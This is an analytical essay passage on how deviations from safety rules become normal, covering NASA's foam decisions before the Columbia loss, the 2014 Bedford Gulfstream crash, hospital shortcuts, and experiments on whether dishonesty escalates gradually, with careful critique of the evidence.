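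Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that NASA had budgeted for replacing damaged tiles before the shuttle flew, so its staff could treat foam damage as maintenance from the first flight. The slide into accepting that damage was therefore shorter than the table suggests. Most of NASA's experience with foam damage was with tiles, but the front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, and NASA had never tested what a large piece of ramp foam would do to it.

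### The review that cleared the next flight

The piece that Atlantis lost on October 7, 2002, struck one of the boosters and left a gouge three inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as managers had done after every earlier known ramp loss. This time, managers led by Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle program, declined. They asked the tank office to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5, although the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. They later postponed the deadline until after the flight that followed STS-113, which was Columbia's.

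Schedule pressure probably led managers to prefer the lighter label. To regain credibility with the White House and Congress, NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which meant ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Calling the foam loss an anomaly would not necessarily have caused a long delay, though, since NASA had closed one of the 1992 anomalies two days before the next launch. Managers saw nothing wrong with the lighter label because, in their long experience, foam had been harmless.

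At a review on October 31, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued for launching STS-113. He said that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that experienced people had built the ramp, and that its design had not changed, although the Board found that it had. He also said that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before, but that chance could have been too high all along.

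NASA knew of four times that a large piece of the ramp had come off, and the risk should have been judged from those four losses rather than from all 112 flights. By the calculation used above for the O-rings, four losses without a disaster are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 53% per loss.

NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam on the next flight. Its analysts counted only the 61 flights since the last ramp loss they knew of, which left out three earlier losses. They also treated the left and right ramps as equally risky, although nobody had ever seen the right one shed foam. Using the Board's figure of 10% per flight, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19%.

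The head of the safety office questioned Smelser's reasoning, and the meeting agreed to change "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". Managers had acknowledged a danger but changed nothing on the tank. STS-113 launched at night, so no pictures show whether it lost foam. Nobody raised the October foam loss at the review for Columbia's flight, because the rules required discussion only of anomalies and the loss had not been classified as one.

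### Three requests for pictures

The day after Columbia's launch, photo analysts saw on film that a piece of foam had hit the shuttle. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its climb, and no camera showed the damage, so their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, about having the military photograph the wing in orbit. This was the first of three requests for images, all of which failed.

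Contractor engineers initially classified the strike as "out-of-family", which under NASA's procedures should have led to a "tiger team" with defined powers. The engineers instead formed a Debris Assessment Team that no program manager led. Managers canceled the request from Kennedy and, as the Board recounts, apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had bypassed "proper channels". They told the team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain how. The team could hardly prove that the wing was damaged without pictures of it. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

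Without pictures, the team relied on Crater, a Boeing computer model of impact damage. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was meant for. The engineers reported that their results were uncertain, but others left out that warning when they condensed the briefing to three minutes for the mission's managers.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had attended the October review. On January 21 she looked up the argument made there and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She was concerned about the next mission, which would need a better argument and whose launch she was also managing. Ham rejected the reasoning behind the October decision but kept its conclusion, telling meetings that foam was a maintenance matter, so trust in a precedent does not fully explain her view. The Board thought that managers might have reacted differently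 to the strike if NASA had taken the October loss more seriously, but a stricter review might not have changed a conclusion that Ham held without accepting the argument for it.

NASA had reacted differently in December 1988, when debris hit Atlantis on the second flight after Challenger. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm, but its managers also declined to have the military photograph the shuttle. The contrast suggests that NASA had become less cautious, though two flights are a small sample.

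### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months while it redesigned the booster joint. It moved control of the program from Houston to headquarters to make it harder for its centers to keep problems to themselves. It began recording all anomalies to spot trends, included working engineers at every level of the flight reviews, and brought astronauts into management. The managers responsible for the launch decision transferred or retired early.

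NASA never fully carried out one of the most important reforms the Rogers Commission had asked for, a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each center kept its own safety staff, who depended largely on the shuttle program for their funding. Other reforms weakened over time. The program lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA cut safety staff and left more of the checking to contractors. The shuttle flew 87 missions without a loss between the two accidents, which made these savings look safe. According to the Board, the number of reforms also helped persuade people that the system was sound.

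Vaughan also faults the Rogers Commission, which blamed managers for poor decisions and communication but did not address the budgets and goals that the White House and Congress set. That omission may be why the schedule pressure came back. But ordinary forgetting would have left a similar record, and Vaughan acknowledges that nobody can tell how much forgetting contributed.

### How much is hindsight?

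Something unexpected happened on every shuttle flight. Investigators who start from the two problems that killed people will find warnings of both, but may overlook the many accepted anomalies that never caused an accident. The Board conceded part of this objection. It noted that engineers had received weak and mixed signals, separated by flights on which the problem did not appear, and that Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette works only in hindsight, because a player, unlike the engineers, knows that the gun may be loaded. NASA also grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, over problems it did consider dangerous, such as faulty wiring. Vaughan adds that an accident draws attention away from the mistakes that earlier reforms prevented.

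Even a careful analyst might not have singled out foam. In 1990 the risk researchers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing a shuttle to tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Debris accounted for about 40% of that risk, or about 1 in 2,500 per flight. The Board's comparison of foam with O-rings cannot establish how often an accepted anomaly leads to disaster. That would require a list of every anomaly NASA accepted and what happened afterward.

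But the October review would have been flawed even if Columbia had landed safely. It made a false claim about the design, counted flights selectively, and set a deadline that fell after the flights it should have protected. Ham called the rationale lousy eleven days before the accident, so she was not judging it in hindsight.

The two histories also differ in their written warnings. Engineers wrote alarmed memos about the O-rings, but the Board found no similar series of memos about foam from before Columbia's launch. NASA may have normalized foam more completely, or people may simply not have known what foam could do to the wing.

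### An authority without a schedule

In October 2002 the managers who decided whether the foam loss counted as an anomaly were also responsible for the launch schedule. To separate these jobs, the Board recommended an independent technical authority that would maintain the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze trends and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

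NASA had trouble setting up the authority the Board recommended. Vaughan reports that after hearing that the Board would recommend a new safety center, NASA rushed to design one before it knew the details. The resulting NASA Engineering and Safety Center could recheck recurring problems that engineers had judged harmless, but it was not the authority the Board had in mind. NASA then began work on a separate body, over objections from staff who thought it put accountability in the wrong place. A task group led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey also reviewed NASA's response to the recommendations, but NASA (2005) described the group's job as assessing whether the next flight was ready. Vaughan's account and the task group's review both came too early to show whether the authority would refuse a waiver when refusing could delay a launch.

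Independence would not have been enough in October 2002, because the poor 99% estimate came from a safety office outside the shuttle program. Independence also did not supply missing knowledge. On the first flight after Columbia, in 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off a different part of the tank and missed the shuttle. Hale, by then the program's manager, said "we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss", according to *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005).

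The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without another loss and retired in 2011. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. At that rate, it had about a 68% chance of flying another 22 missions without a loss even if none of its reforms had worked.

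## Skipped checks in cockpits and hospitals

NASA's managers signed off on the damage they accepted, but people in a cockpit or an operating room can usually depart from the rules without anyone's approval. Someone skips a step, nothing goes wrong, and the shorter routine becomes normal. Nobody writes down a reason, so investigators have to reconstruct the habit from recordings and interviews.

### The Bedford crash

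On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to lift off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts. It ran off the end of the runway, crashed into a ravine and burned. All seven people aboard died.

The aircraft could not fly because its controls were locked. When a G-IV is parked, a set of hooks called the gust lock keeps the wind from moving the elevators, ailerons and rudder, which steer the plane in flight. The pilots should have released the lock when they started the engines. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, concludes that they never did. They also skipped the check due after engine start, in which pilots move each control as far as it will go in both directions. The check would have revealed the lock at once. In the 11 minutes between boarding and reaching the runway, the voice recorder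 picked up no mention of any of the five checklists due before takeoff.

A mechanical stop that should have kept the throttles nearly closed while the lock was on also failed. On nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times as far as Gulfstream intended. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the stop after reviewing drawings, without a working test. During the takeoff roll, the pilot flying noticed that the throttles were stuck but continued, and then said "lock is on" seven times in about 13 seconds. For most of that time, the crew could still have stopped the plane on the pavement.

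One of them apparently tried instead to free the stuck gust lock by briefly cutting hydraulic pressure to the controls, a shortcut some G-IV pilots used to avoid shutting down the engines. Gulfstream had not approved it, but it works when the aircraft is parked or taxiing slowly. At 150 knots, air pressure on the elevators held the lock's hooks in place, and releasing them would have taken a push of about 189 pounds, more than almost any pilot could manage.

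A second recorder held data on 176 takeoffs over nine months, all by the same two pilots. Before the 175 takeoffs that preceded the crash, they had made a complete control check twice, a partial one 16 times, and none 157 times.

The elevators moved normally on all of those takeoffs as the aircraft gained speed, so the check would not have found a locked elevator. The NTSB suggests that crews start to think a check matters less when they never find anything wrong by doing it. But like the shuttle's safe flights, that experience was weak evidence that skipping the check was safe. Even if skipping it led to disaster once in 1,000 takeoffs, a crew would have about an 85% chance of getting through 157 of them unharmed.

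The Bedford crew clearly had a fixed standard. The manufacturer's manual included the check, and the aircraft's owners had warned their pilots in writing that they could be fired for willfully disregarding procedures. Both pilots probably knew about the check, since they completed refresher training in September 2013, early in the recorded period. Showing that one omission led to the next is harder, because the pilots were already in the habit of skipping the check when the recordings began. The best evidence of a change comes from another pilot, who had flown with one of them two or three times several years earlier and recalled a complete check before each flight.

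The NTSB says that "procedural drift", a growing gap between written guidance and practice, "likely played a role", but admits that it had little hard evidence about the pilots' reasons. It calls their noncompliance intentional but says it did not know whether they consciously skipped the check that night. After so many repetitions, they may have skipped it without deciding to.

The two pilots' working conditions would have made it easy to keep a private routine. They flew almost exclusively with each other, and the senior one was the company's chief pilot, responsible for catching such lapses. The company did not monitor its flight data. It had passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not watch the crew fly. Large airlines constantly pair pilots with new colleagues, which the NTSB thinks makes it harder for a crew to develop its own habits.

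### How often other crews skip the check

The NTSB found no data on how many business pilots skipped the control check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to find out. The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Its definitions are close enough to the NTSB's for a rough comparison:

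| Control check before takeoff | Bedford crew, 175 takeoffs | NBAA sample, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 82% |
| Partial | 9% | 16% |
| None | 90% | 2% |

The Bedford crew was extreme compared with this sample, although the NTSB had suggested that it might not be an outlier. But the sample includes only operators that monitor their flight data, about 1% of the total, and they are probably more careful than the rest. It may also include crews like the one at Bedford that don't show up in the averages. The 2,923 flights without any check could come from a few crews who never did it or from many who occasionally forgot, and only the first would look like normalization. Some partial checks may reflect confusion, since the NBAA found that manufacturers describe the check in different ways.

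News of the crash had little lasting effect. The share of flights without any check fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% after it, but was back up to 2.03% by the end of 2015. Part of the fall may have been unrelated to the crash, because the worst month was January 2013, well before it. The share of flights with only partial checks hardly changed.

Airline crews also depart from procedure often. The NTSB cites audits of more than 20,000 airline flights, 49% of which included at least one intentional departure. That figure covers every kind of departure, so it isn't comparable to the 18% for a single check. But it suggests that regularly changing a pilot's partners isn't enough to stop these departures.

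These base rates matter because most research on drift, like the comparison of NASA's foam with its O-rings, begins with a disaster. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on drift in healthcare, observes that warning signs always seem to turn up afterward. Finding drift before disasters doesn't show that drift usually leads to disaster. Suppose that 10,000 crews habitually skip a check and one of them crashes because of it. Investigators who study only crashes will find a skipped check in every case, although only 1 in 10,000 of the crews that skipped it crashed.

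To measure the danger, researchers would need to compare the accident rates of crews who skip the check and crews who perform it. The NBAA counted 25,381 flights with an incomplete or missing check but did not compare their accident rate with that of the other flights. The NTSB cites industry data linking noncompliance to later crew errors, but a difficult flight or a careless crew could cause both. The check would have exposed the lock at Bedford, but it is still unknown how often skipping it leads to a crash.

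### Two models of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained drift without assuming that anyone is careless. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organization runs out of money if work crosses the first, people can't bear the workload beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push toward lower cost and workers toward less effort, and both tend to move work closer to an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job and keep the ones that save time or money. They feel the limits on money and effort every day, but often can't see the safety boundary until somebody crosses it. Safety campaigns push the other way, though perhaps only while they last, which would fit the brief improvement in the NBAA's figures.

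Backup protections make the safety boundary even harder to see. When several defenses guard against the same accident, removing one has no visible effect. On a G-IV, the control check catches a gust lock that the pilots forgot to release, so skipping the check does no harm on flights when they remember. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce this drift, but the simulation doesn't show that real workplaces meet those assumptions.

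Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organizational researcher, developed the idea of "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book examines an accident on April 14, 1994, when the pilots of two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An Air Force radar plane was supposed to be controlling the area at the time.

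Snook defined practical drift as the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedures require. Planners write rules for a whole operation, assuming that its units will have to work closely together. Day to day, the units rarely depend on one another, so each adapts the rules to its own job. The adaptations work, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to operate. They cause trouble when the units suddenly do depend on one another, because each expects the others to be following the original plan.

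In Iraq, the helicopter crews had become used to staying on the radio frequency meant for flights outside the zone, so they and the fighter pilots could not hear each other. They also routinely entered the zone before the fighters' first sweep of the day, while the F-15 pilots expected to be the first to enter. Neither habit was especially dangerous until the two groups met. The helicopters in Snook's case also used the wrong electronic identification code for the zone, but this wasn't normalization, because the crews apparently didn't know that a different code applied there and so couldn't have come to accept breaking the rule.

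The NTSB took the term "procedural drift" from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who extended the idea to whole industries in *Drift into Failure* (2011). Dekker argues that an organization can slide toward disaster in small steps that each make sense locally, often with the regulator's agreement. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after the airline gradually lengthened the time between greasings of a screw in the tail. This account explains why nobody raised an alarm, but it is much easier to apply after a crash than before one, because organizations that adapt successfully also change in small, locally sensible steps. A safety manager still needs a way to tell which steps to stop.

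### Hospital routines

*The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) collects examples of staff who routinely broke rules they knew. In one, a medical student watched a surgeon accidentally touch an instrument to his face mask and carry on without replacing it. Five minutes later the surgeon did it again. A nurse said afterward that it was no big deal, because they would "load the patient with antibiotics". The patient recovered, which gave everyone in the room one more reason to think the nurse was right.

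In another case, an anesthesiologist turned off a patient's ventilator so that a surgeon could take an X-ray. It was meant to be off for a few seconds, but it stayed off and the patient died. Nobody noticed in time because someone had set the operating room's alarms to stay silent indefinitely. Banja, an expert witness in the case, can only guess that the staff found the constant beeping annoying. Like the Bedford pilots, they had lost a safeguard that mattered only when someone made an ordinary mistake.

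Staff often think they are breaking a rule for good reasons. Nurses in a neonatal unit were supposed to have a colleague watch them throw away leftover medicine, to guard against theft. They found this insulting and slow, so they shared their passwords and entered each other's instead. Others stay silent because challenging a colleague is unpleasant. A survey of more than 1,700 healthcare workers, which Banja cites, found that most thought it difficult or impossible to confront people about such behavior. Newcomers may notice a lax practice and then stop noticing it. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study based on hospital interviews, a participant describes a clinician who at first found the hospital's process for obtaining blood oddly loose. The clinician said that after a while people there simply accept it.

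These examples make the process believable, but they come from memory, and most include no measurements over time. *Banja: Shortcuts and normalization of deviance* (2010) cites a study in which about 17% of anesthesiologists disconnected blood pressure or heart monitors before the patient woke up. This single count shows how common the shortcut was, but not whether it had spread.

*The natural lifespan of a safety policy* (Maurice, Auroy and Vincent, 2010) follows a single rule from its start. An anesthesia ward began requiring its doctors to record, the day before surgery, which drugs they planned to use. The researchers checked 717 patient records from before the rule, just after it, and six and twelve months later, without telling the staff about the study. Compliance rose at first, reaching as high as 86% for some items, and then declined. A major trigger of the decline was a senior colleague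 who didn't comply.

This is better evidence than a disaster report because the researchers chose the rule before they knew how things would turn out. The senior colleague's example also looks like a precedent. But the study covered only one ward and one piece of paperwork, and some of the decline may be due to the novelty wearing off. Doctors might also have dropped the rule because they judged it useless, rightly or wrongly, rather than because they had grown used to a danger.

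### What the research adds up to

In their review, Sedlar and colleagues sorted explanations from 33 papers into seven themes. Four concern the organization: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces. The others are growing used to risk, a lack of bad consequences, and how well people respond to early warnings. In their version of the cycle, growing used to a risk helps start the departures as well as sustain them.

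The review also describes how safety measures can backfire. A new protective device can make people feel safe enough to drop an older precaution. Frequent alarms lose their meaning, and on some railway journeys drivers see only caution signals the whole way.

Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three of those papers discussed people growing used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on process industries such as oil and chemicals. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they don't show that nurses get used to danger less than refinery workers do. Sedlar and colleagues suspect that a culture of individual blame keeps the subject hidden in hospitals.

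The evidence behind the cycle is thin. Sedlar and colleagues report that 21 of the papers used secondary data and that seven of "the remaining 13" were case studies. Those figures add up to 34 papers, not 33, but either way few contained new observations. One author did all the coding, and the team did not grade the papers' quality and dropped 20 candidates because it couldn't get the full text. The team calls its framework preliminary and untested. It leaves for future research whether a departure without bad consequences makes people more likely to depart again, which is the theory's central claim.

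### When the rule is the problem

Rasmussen argued that people never follow rules exactly. Investigators can therefore find a broken rule after almost any accident, and what they call an error depends on which procedure they compare the work against. Some rules are also bad. Sedlar and colleagues cite workers who say they could not meet their targets if they followed every rule, nurses who skip barcode scans because a faulty scanner would make them late with a patient's medicine, and firefighters who say their protective gear gets in the way of saving lives.

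Supporters of an approach called Safety-II study why work usually goes well. *Partners at Care Transitions* describes their view that clinicians succeed partly because they adapt procedures to unpredictable conditions. Safety-II supporters also look for "positive deviance", in which people or teams do unusually well under the same constraints as everyone else. These people or teams deviate from average results but may not break any rule.

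Banja proposes questions for judging a violation. Had the organization taught the person the rule? Do most colleagues ignore it, and if so, is it really necessary? Would a reasonable person have done the same, and did exhaustion or faulty equipment play a part? These questions are good for deciding whether to punish someone but less useful for deciding whether the practice is safe, because a rule that everyone ignores may be pointless, or everyone may have normalized the same danger.

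It helps more to ask what the rule protects against and whether the new practice still provides that protection. In one of Banja's examples, a neonatal phlebotomist tore the fingertip off her glove to feel a baby's vein and avoid repeated needle sticks. She had a good reason, but baring her finger removed the protection against infection, and she put nothing in its place. Sharing passwords likewise defeated the purpose of having a second nurse watch. If a scanner is broken and a nurse has a colleague confirm the patient and the drug instead, the nurse has departed from the procedure but kept most of its protection.

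Sensible adaptations also tend to vary with conditions, as when a crew skips a check only in an emergency, but the Bedford pilots skipped all or part of theirs 173 times out of 175. The check was workable, since crews in the NBAA's sample completed it on 82% of flights.

An approach is unstable if the aircraft nears the runway too fast or too high, for example. Most airlines tell crews to break off an unstable approach and try again, but the NTSB cites data showing that crews continue 97% of them. The limits that define an unstable approach may be too strict, or pilots may have become used to a real danger. Airlines could find out by comparing the outcomes of landings after unstable and stable approaches.

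Even when a workaround is useful, someone needs to find out where it stops working. Cutting the hydraulic pressure freed a G-IV's gust lock at taxiing speed. If pilots had reported the trick to Gulfstream, its engineers could have tested it and either banned it or written down its limits. As an informal tip, it came with no warning that it would fail during takeoff.

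## Experiments on small and gradual dishonesty

Sedlar and colleagues left open whether getting away with one departure from the rules makes people more likely to do it again. Crash reports can't settle this, because the Bedford pilots chose their own habits. Psychologists can randomly assign people to face either a series of small temptations or a single large one, then compare what the two groups do at the end.

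Small steps could be dangerous for at least three reasons. People may fail to notice a gradual change. They may notice it but justify each act by the one before, which was nearly as bad. Or they may feel uneasy the first time and less so each time after. The remedy depends on the cause. A reminder of the original limit should help people who haven't noticed the change, but it won't do much for people who know the limit and have already justified crossing it.

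### Failing to notice small changes

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) had 76 people check estimates of the money in jars of pennies. Each person saw 16 photographs of jars holding about $10, each with an estimate, and could approve an estimate only by signing a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. For half the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of the last six estimates, compared with 24% for the abrupt group.

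The 10% rule was a fixed standard, and the gradual estimates exceeded it from round 4 onward. Approvers had a slight incentive to approve these estimates anyway. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but one time in ten a computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if it was too far off. For a $14 estimate, the expected gain from approving was at most 6 cents.

A later experiment paid half of its 148 participants a flat fee, which removed this incentive. Those participants approved fewer inflated estimates, but the gradual group still approved more than the abrupt group, 31% against 16%.

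The last of the four experiments was the best test of whether people failed to notice inflated estimates, because its 65 participants gained nothing by ignoring them. They earned $1 each time they correctly judged whether an estimate was accurate to within 10%. The gradual group still approved 19% of the inflated estimates, compared with 3% in the abrupt group.

Even taken at face value, this result could mean that participants honestly misjudged the amounts rather than overlooked misconduct. Nobody told them the true amounts during these rounds, and the gradual group had seen increasingly high estimates for similar jars. In another of the experiments, 74 people made their own estimates after judging the inflated ones, and were paid only if they came close. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the gradual group seems to have partly believed the inflated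 estimates.

There are also serious doubts about the data. Harvard found research misconduct in other work by Gino, who has denied wrongdoing. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report the source of the data in their joint papers, Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, that he never had the raw data, and that he has no data to reproduce the results with. In February 2025 he added that a direct replication of a representative experiment had failed, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. According to the site, he has also lost faith in another paper he wrote with Gino, after a replication of that one failed too.

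None of this shows that anyone fabricated the 2009 data, but the paper contains at least one error. For the experiment with 74 people, it reports a statistical test on 200 approval decisions, although 74 people making two decisions each would give 148. The published chi-square of 24.10 is exactly the result of entering 43% and 12% as 43 and 12 decisions out of 100 each. The correct figure is about 18, which would still be a clear difference, so the error was probably a slip.

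Without these experiments, there is little direct evidence that people overlook misconduct because it grows slowly. Gino and Bazerman cite earlier work in which people missed gradual visual changes. That finding doesn't depend on their data, but it is only indirect evidence that people would miss a gradual change in someone's honesty.

### Justifying the next act by the last

David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues studied people's own cheating in experiments published in 2015. Participants worked through three rounds of problems, and the pay per problem rose from 25 cents in the first round to $2.50 in the last. Big Think quotes the team as reporting that 50% cheated in the first round and 60% in the last. In a second group, which had no chance to cheat until the last round, about 30% cheated in that round.

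The rise from 50% to 60% is hard to interpret by itself, because the pay had gone up tenfold. The comparison between 60% and 30% is more useful, since both groups stood to earn $2.50 per problem. The team's explanation is that people who have rationalized a minor offense find it easier to rationalize a worse one. *How unethical behavior becomes habit* compares this to employees who start by taking home office supplies or exaggerating their mileage.

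Their design can't separate justification from learning, though, because people who cheated in the first two rounds also found out that nobody stopped them, while the second group had no such evidence. Someone who cares only about being caught would also cheat more in the first group, without needing any excuse. Since at most 50% of the first group cheated in round one, at least a sixth of those who cheated at the end hadn't cheated at the start.

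The team also found that people did not cheat when they had just thought about risks and bad outcomes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Thinking about these might have kept them from making excuses or reminded them that they could be caught.

An experimenter trying to isolate the effect of justification would have to give two groups the same evidence that cheating goes unpunished, but let only one group cheat. Even then, an early lapse may have opposite effects on different people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed, because some people make up for a lapse with good deeds.

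### When people prefer one large bribe

Nils Köbis, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found the opposite of a slippery slope in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). In the first of four experiments, 86 students each played the head of a construction company. Over five rounds, they bid against a rival for a contract worth $120,000, with $50,000 each to spend. The higher bidder won, and the two split the prize if their bids were equal. A computer played both the rival and the public official who awarded the contract.

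Some students could bribe the official with a private vacation, which guaranteed them an advantage in the following rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the following rounds, and later add the vacation to get it in all of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports that the two routes cost the same in total. Students were much more likely to give the vacation when they could do so at once, with odds 4.82 times higher according to Pacific Standard.

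The odds ratio of 4.82 compares the odds of giving the bribe, so it doesn't mean that 4.82 times as many people gave it. For instance, if 18% of students worked up to the vacation bribe in steps, the ratio would correspond to about 51% giving it at once. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when players could win real money and when people played all the roles. They also made their data public.

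How directly this contradicts the slippery slope depends on who is in the gradual group. On the gradual route, a student has to agree twice:

P(vacation by steps) = P(banquet) × P(vacation | banquet)

Suppose that 30% of the gradual group give the banquet and 60% of those go on to give the vacation. Then 18% of the group give the vacation, compared with 51% of people who can give it at once. Yet those who have given the banquet are more likely to give the vacation (60%) than people offered that choice immediately (51%). A first small bribe could therefore make a second one more likely, even though fewer people give the vacation when the bribes are gradual. The 60% might also just mean that people who give banquets were readier to bribe from the start. But the abstract describes the gradual group as people who "had previously engaged in minor forms of corruption". If the comparison covers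 only them, it directly contradicts the slippery slope.

Participants rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so taking gradual steps did not hide the difference from them. It also gave them two occasions to feel corrupt instead of one. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* suggests that people can excuse a single act as a one-time thing more easily than they can excuse a series, and that a golden opportunity may feel like something they finally deserve. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that serious misconduct need not start small.

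The slippery slope may seem obvious partly because of how people judge character. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro found in *On the Highway to Hell* that observers expect someone who has done something immoral to behave worse in the future than in the past. This expectation may also make investigators too ready to accept a story of gradual decline.

### A fading emotional response

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, tested whether lies grow with repetition by giving 55 people many chances to lie, without ever asking them to. Each participant looked at a jar of pennies for three seconds, then advised a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, on how much it held. In one block of 60 trials, accurate advice earned both people the most, so the participants' advice showed their honest estimates. In other blocks, inflated advice earned the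 participant money at the partner's expense, earned both of them money, or earned the partner money at the participant's expense.

Participants lied more as a block went on, but only when they stood to gain. The jars held between £15 and £35, and the average lie was about £7 when it hurt the partner and about £13 when it helped both. When averaged across participants, the size of the lies correlated strongly with trial number (0.66 and 0.83), but averaging smooths out individual differences. The upward trend within individuals was more modest, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

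People hardly lied when lying cost them money, so there was little dishonesty that could escalate. Garrett and colleagues then ran a follow-up with 25 people in which some lies helped the participant's partner and cost the participant nothing. Participants told these lies, but at a steady rate. Repetition did not make lies grow unless the liar also profited.

The team scanned 25 of the original participants and focused on brain regions associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala. The same size of lie produced a weaker response later in the block when it was self-serving. The team then asked whether a drop in the response predicted a bigger lie next time. With *B* for the brain signal and *D* for the size of the lie, they tested whether

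*B*ₜ₋₁/*D*ₜ₋₁ − *B*ₜ/*D*ₜ predicts *D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ.

The effect appeared, again only for self-serving lies. The current lie, *D*ₜ, is part of both quantities being compared, so arithmetic alone can produce a correlation. To test this, the team matched people's scans with other people's behavior 1,000 times, and over 95% of these runs failed to produce the effect. This makes an arithmetic artifact less likely, but the sample is still small.

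Of the designs here, this one comes closest to testing a fading emotional response. It gave participants no feedback, so they couldn't learn from results that lying was safe, and it paid them for one randomly chosen trial so that they wouldn't get used to accumulating rewards. But nobody measured how guilty they felt. The amygdala responds to many things, and Garrett and colleagues say they "speculate" when they interpret its weaker signal as weaker emotion. A representative of Wellcome, which helped fund the work, said in Neuroscience News' *How Lying Takes Our Brains Down a ‘Slippery Slope’* that future research would have to test the link.

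Critics have questioned data in other work by Dan Ariely, who helped design this experiment. But Garrett collected the data for this experiment and analyzed them with Tali Sharot.

Later experiments used rolls of a die that people reported themselves, with higher numbers earning more. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, tested 40 people who also had to memorize letters. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, tested 76 students and secretly recorded their first throws, so they could identify each lie. They also describe an earlier experiment by Effron and colleagues. Together with the penny-jar study, the results look like this:

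| Experiment | Rounds | Basis of pay | Lying over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | 60 | One random round | Rose when it paid the liar |
| Effron and colleagues | 20 | All rounds | Rose only at the end |
| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | 90 | All rounds | Average report fell from 3.82 to 3.70, not significantly |
| Wu and colleagues, first group | 20 | One random round | Rose |
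| Wu and colleagues, second group | 20 | All rounds | Rose, then fell |

Wu and colleagues think the pay scheme explains the disagreement, because people who are paid for every round see their earnings build up and are satisfied with less cheating. In two further experiments that paid for every round, lying kept rising only among people dissatisfied with their pay. The effect of pay is plausible but not settled. Wu and colleagues forced their fitted curves to start at zero lies in round zero, which builds in an early rise, and recruited only students who said they were there for the money. Reis and colleagues tried both pay schemes with 46 people and found no effect on lying. Wu and colleagues also found no difference in the overall amount of lying, only in how it changed over the rounds.

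When lying does increase, it may do so slowly. In *Lie to my face*, a face-to-face deception experiment, each further trial raised the log-odds of a lie by 0.002. Over 100 trials, that would take someone from lying half the time to about 55% of the time. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven large preregistered studies, concludes that effects in this field are probably smaller than earlier publications suggested.

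### From one person to an organization

In most of these experiments, participants could recognize that they were being dishonest. Vaughan's engineers mostly believed that they were handling risk properly, so they may have felt no guilt for repetition to reduce. They also had less to gain personally than someone overstating the amount of money in a jar. If lies escalate only when they benefit the liar, as Garrett and colleagues found, their result applies better to an executive hiding losses than to an engineer accepting a damaged seal.

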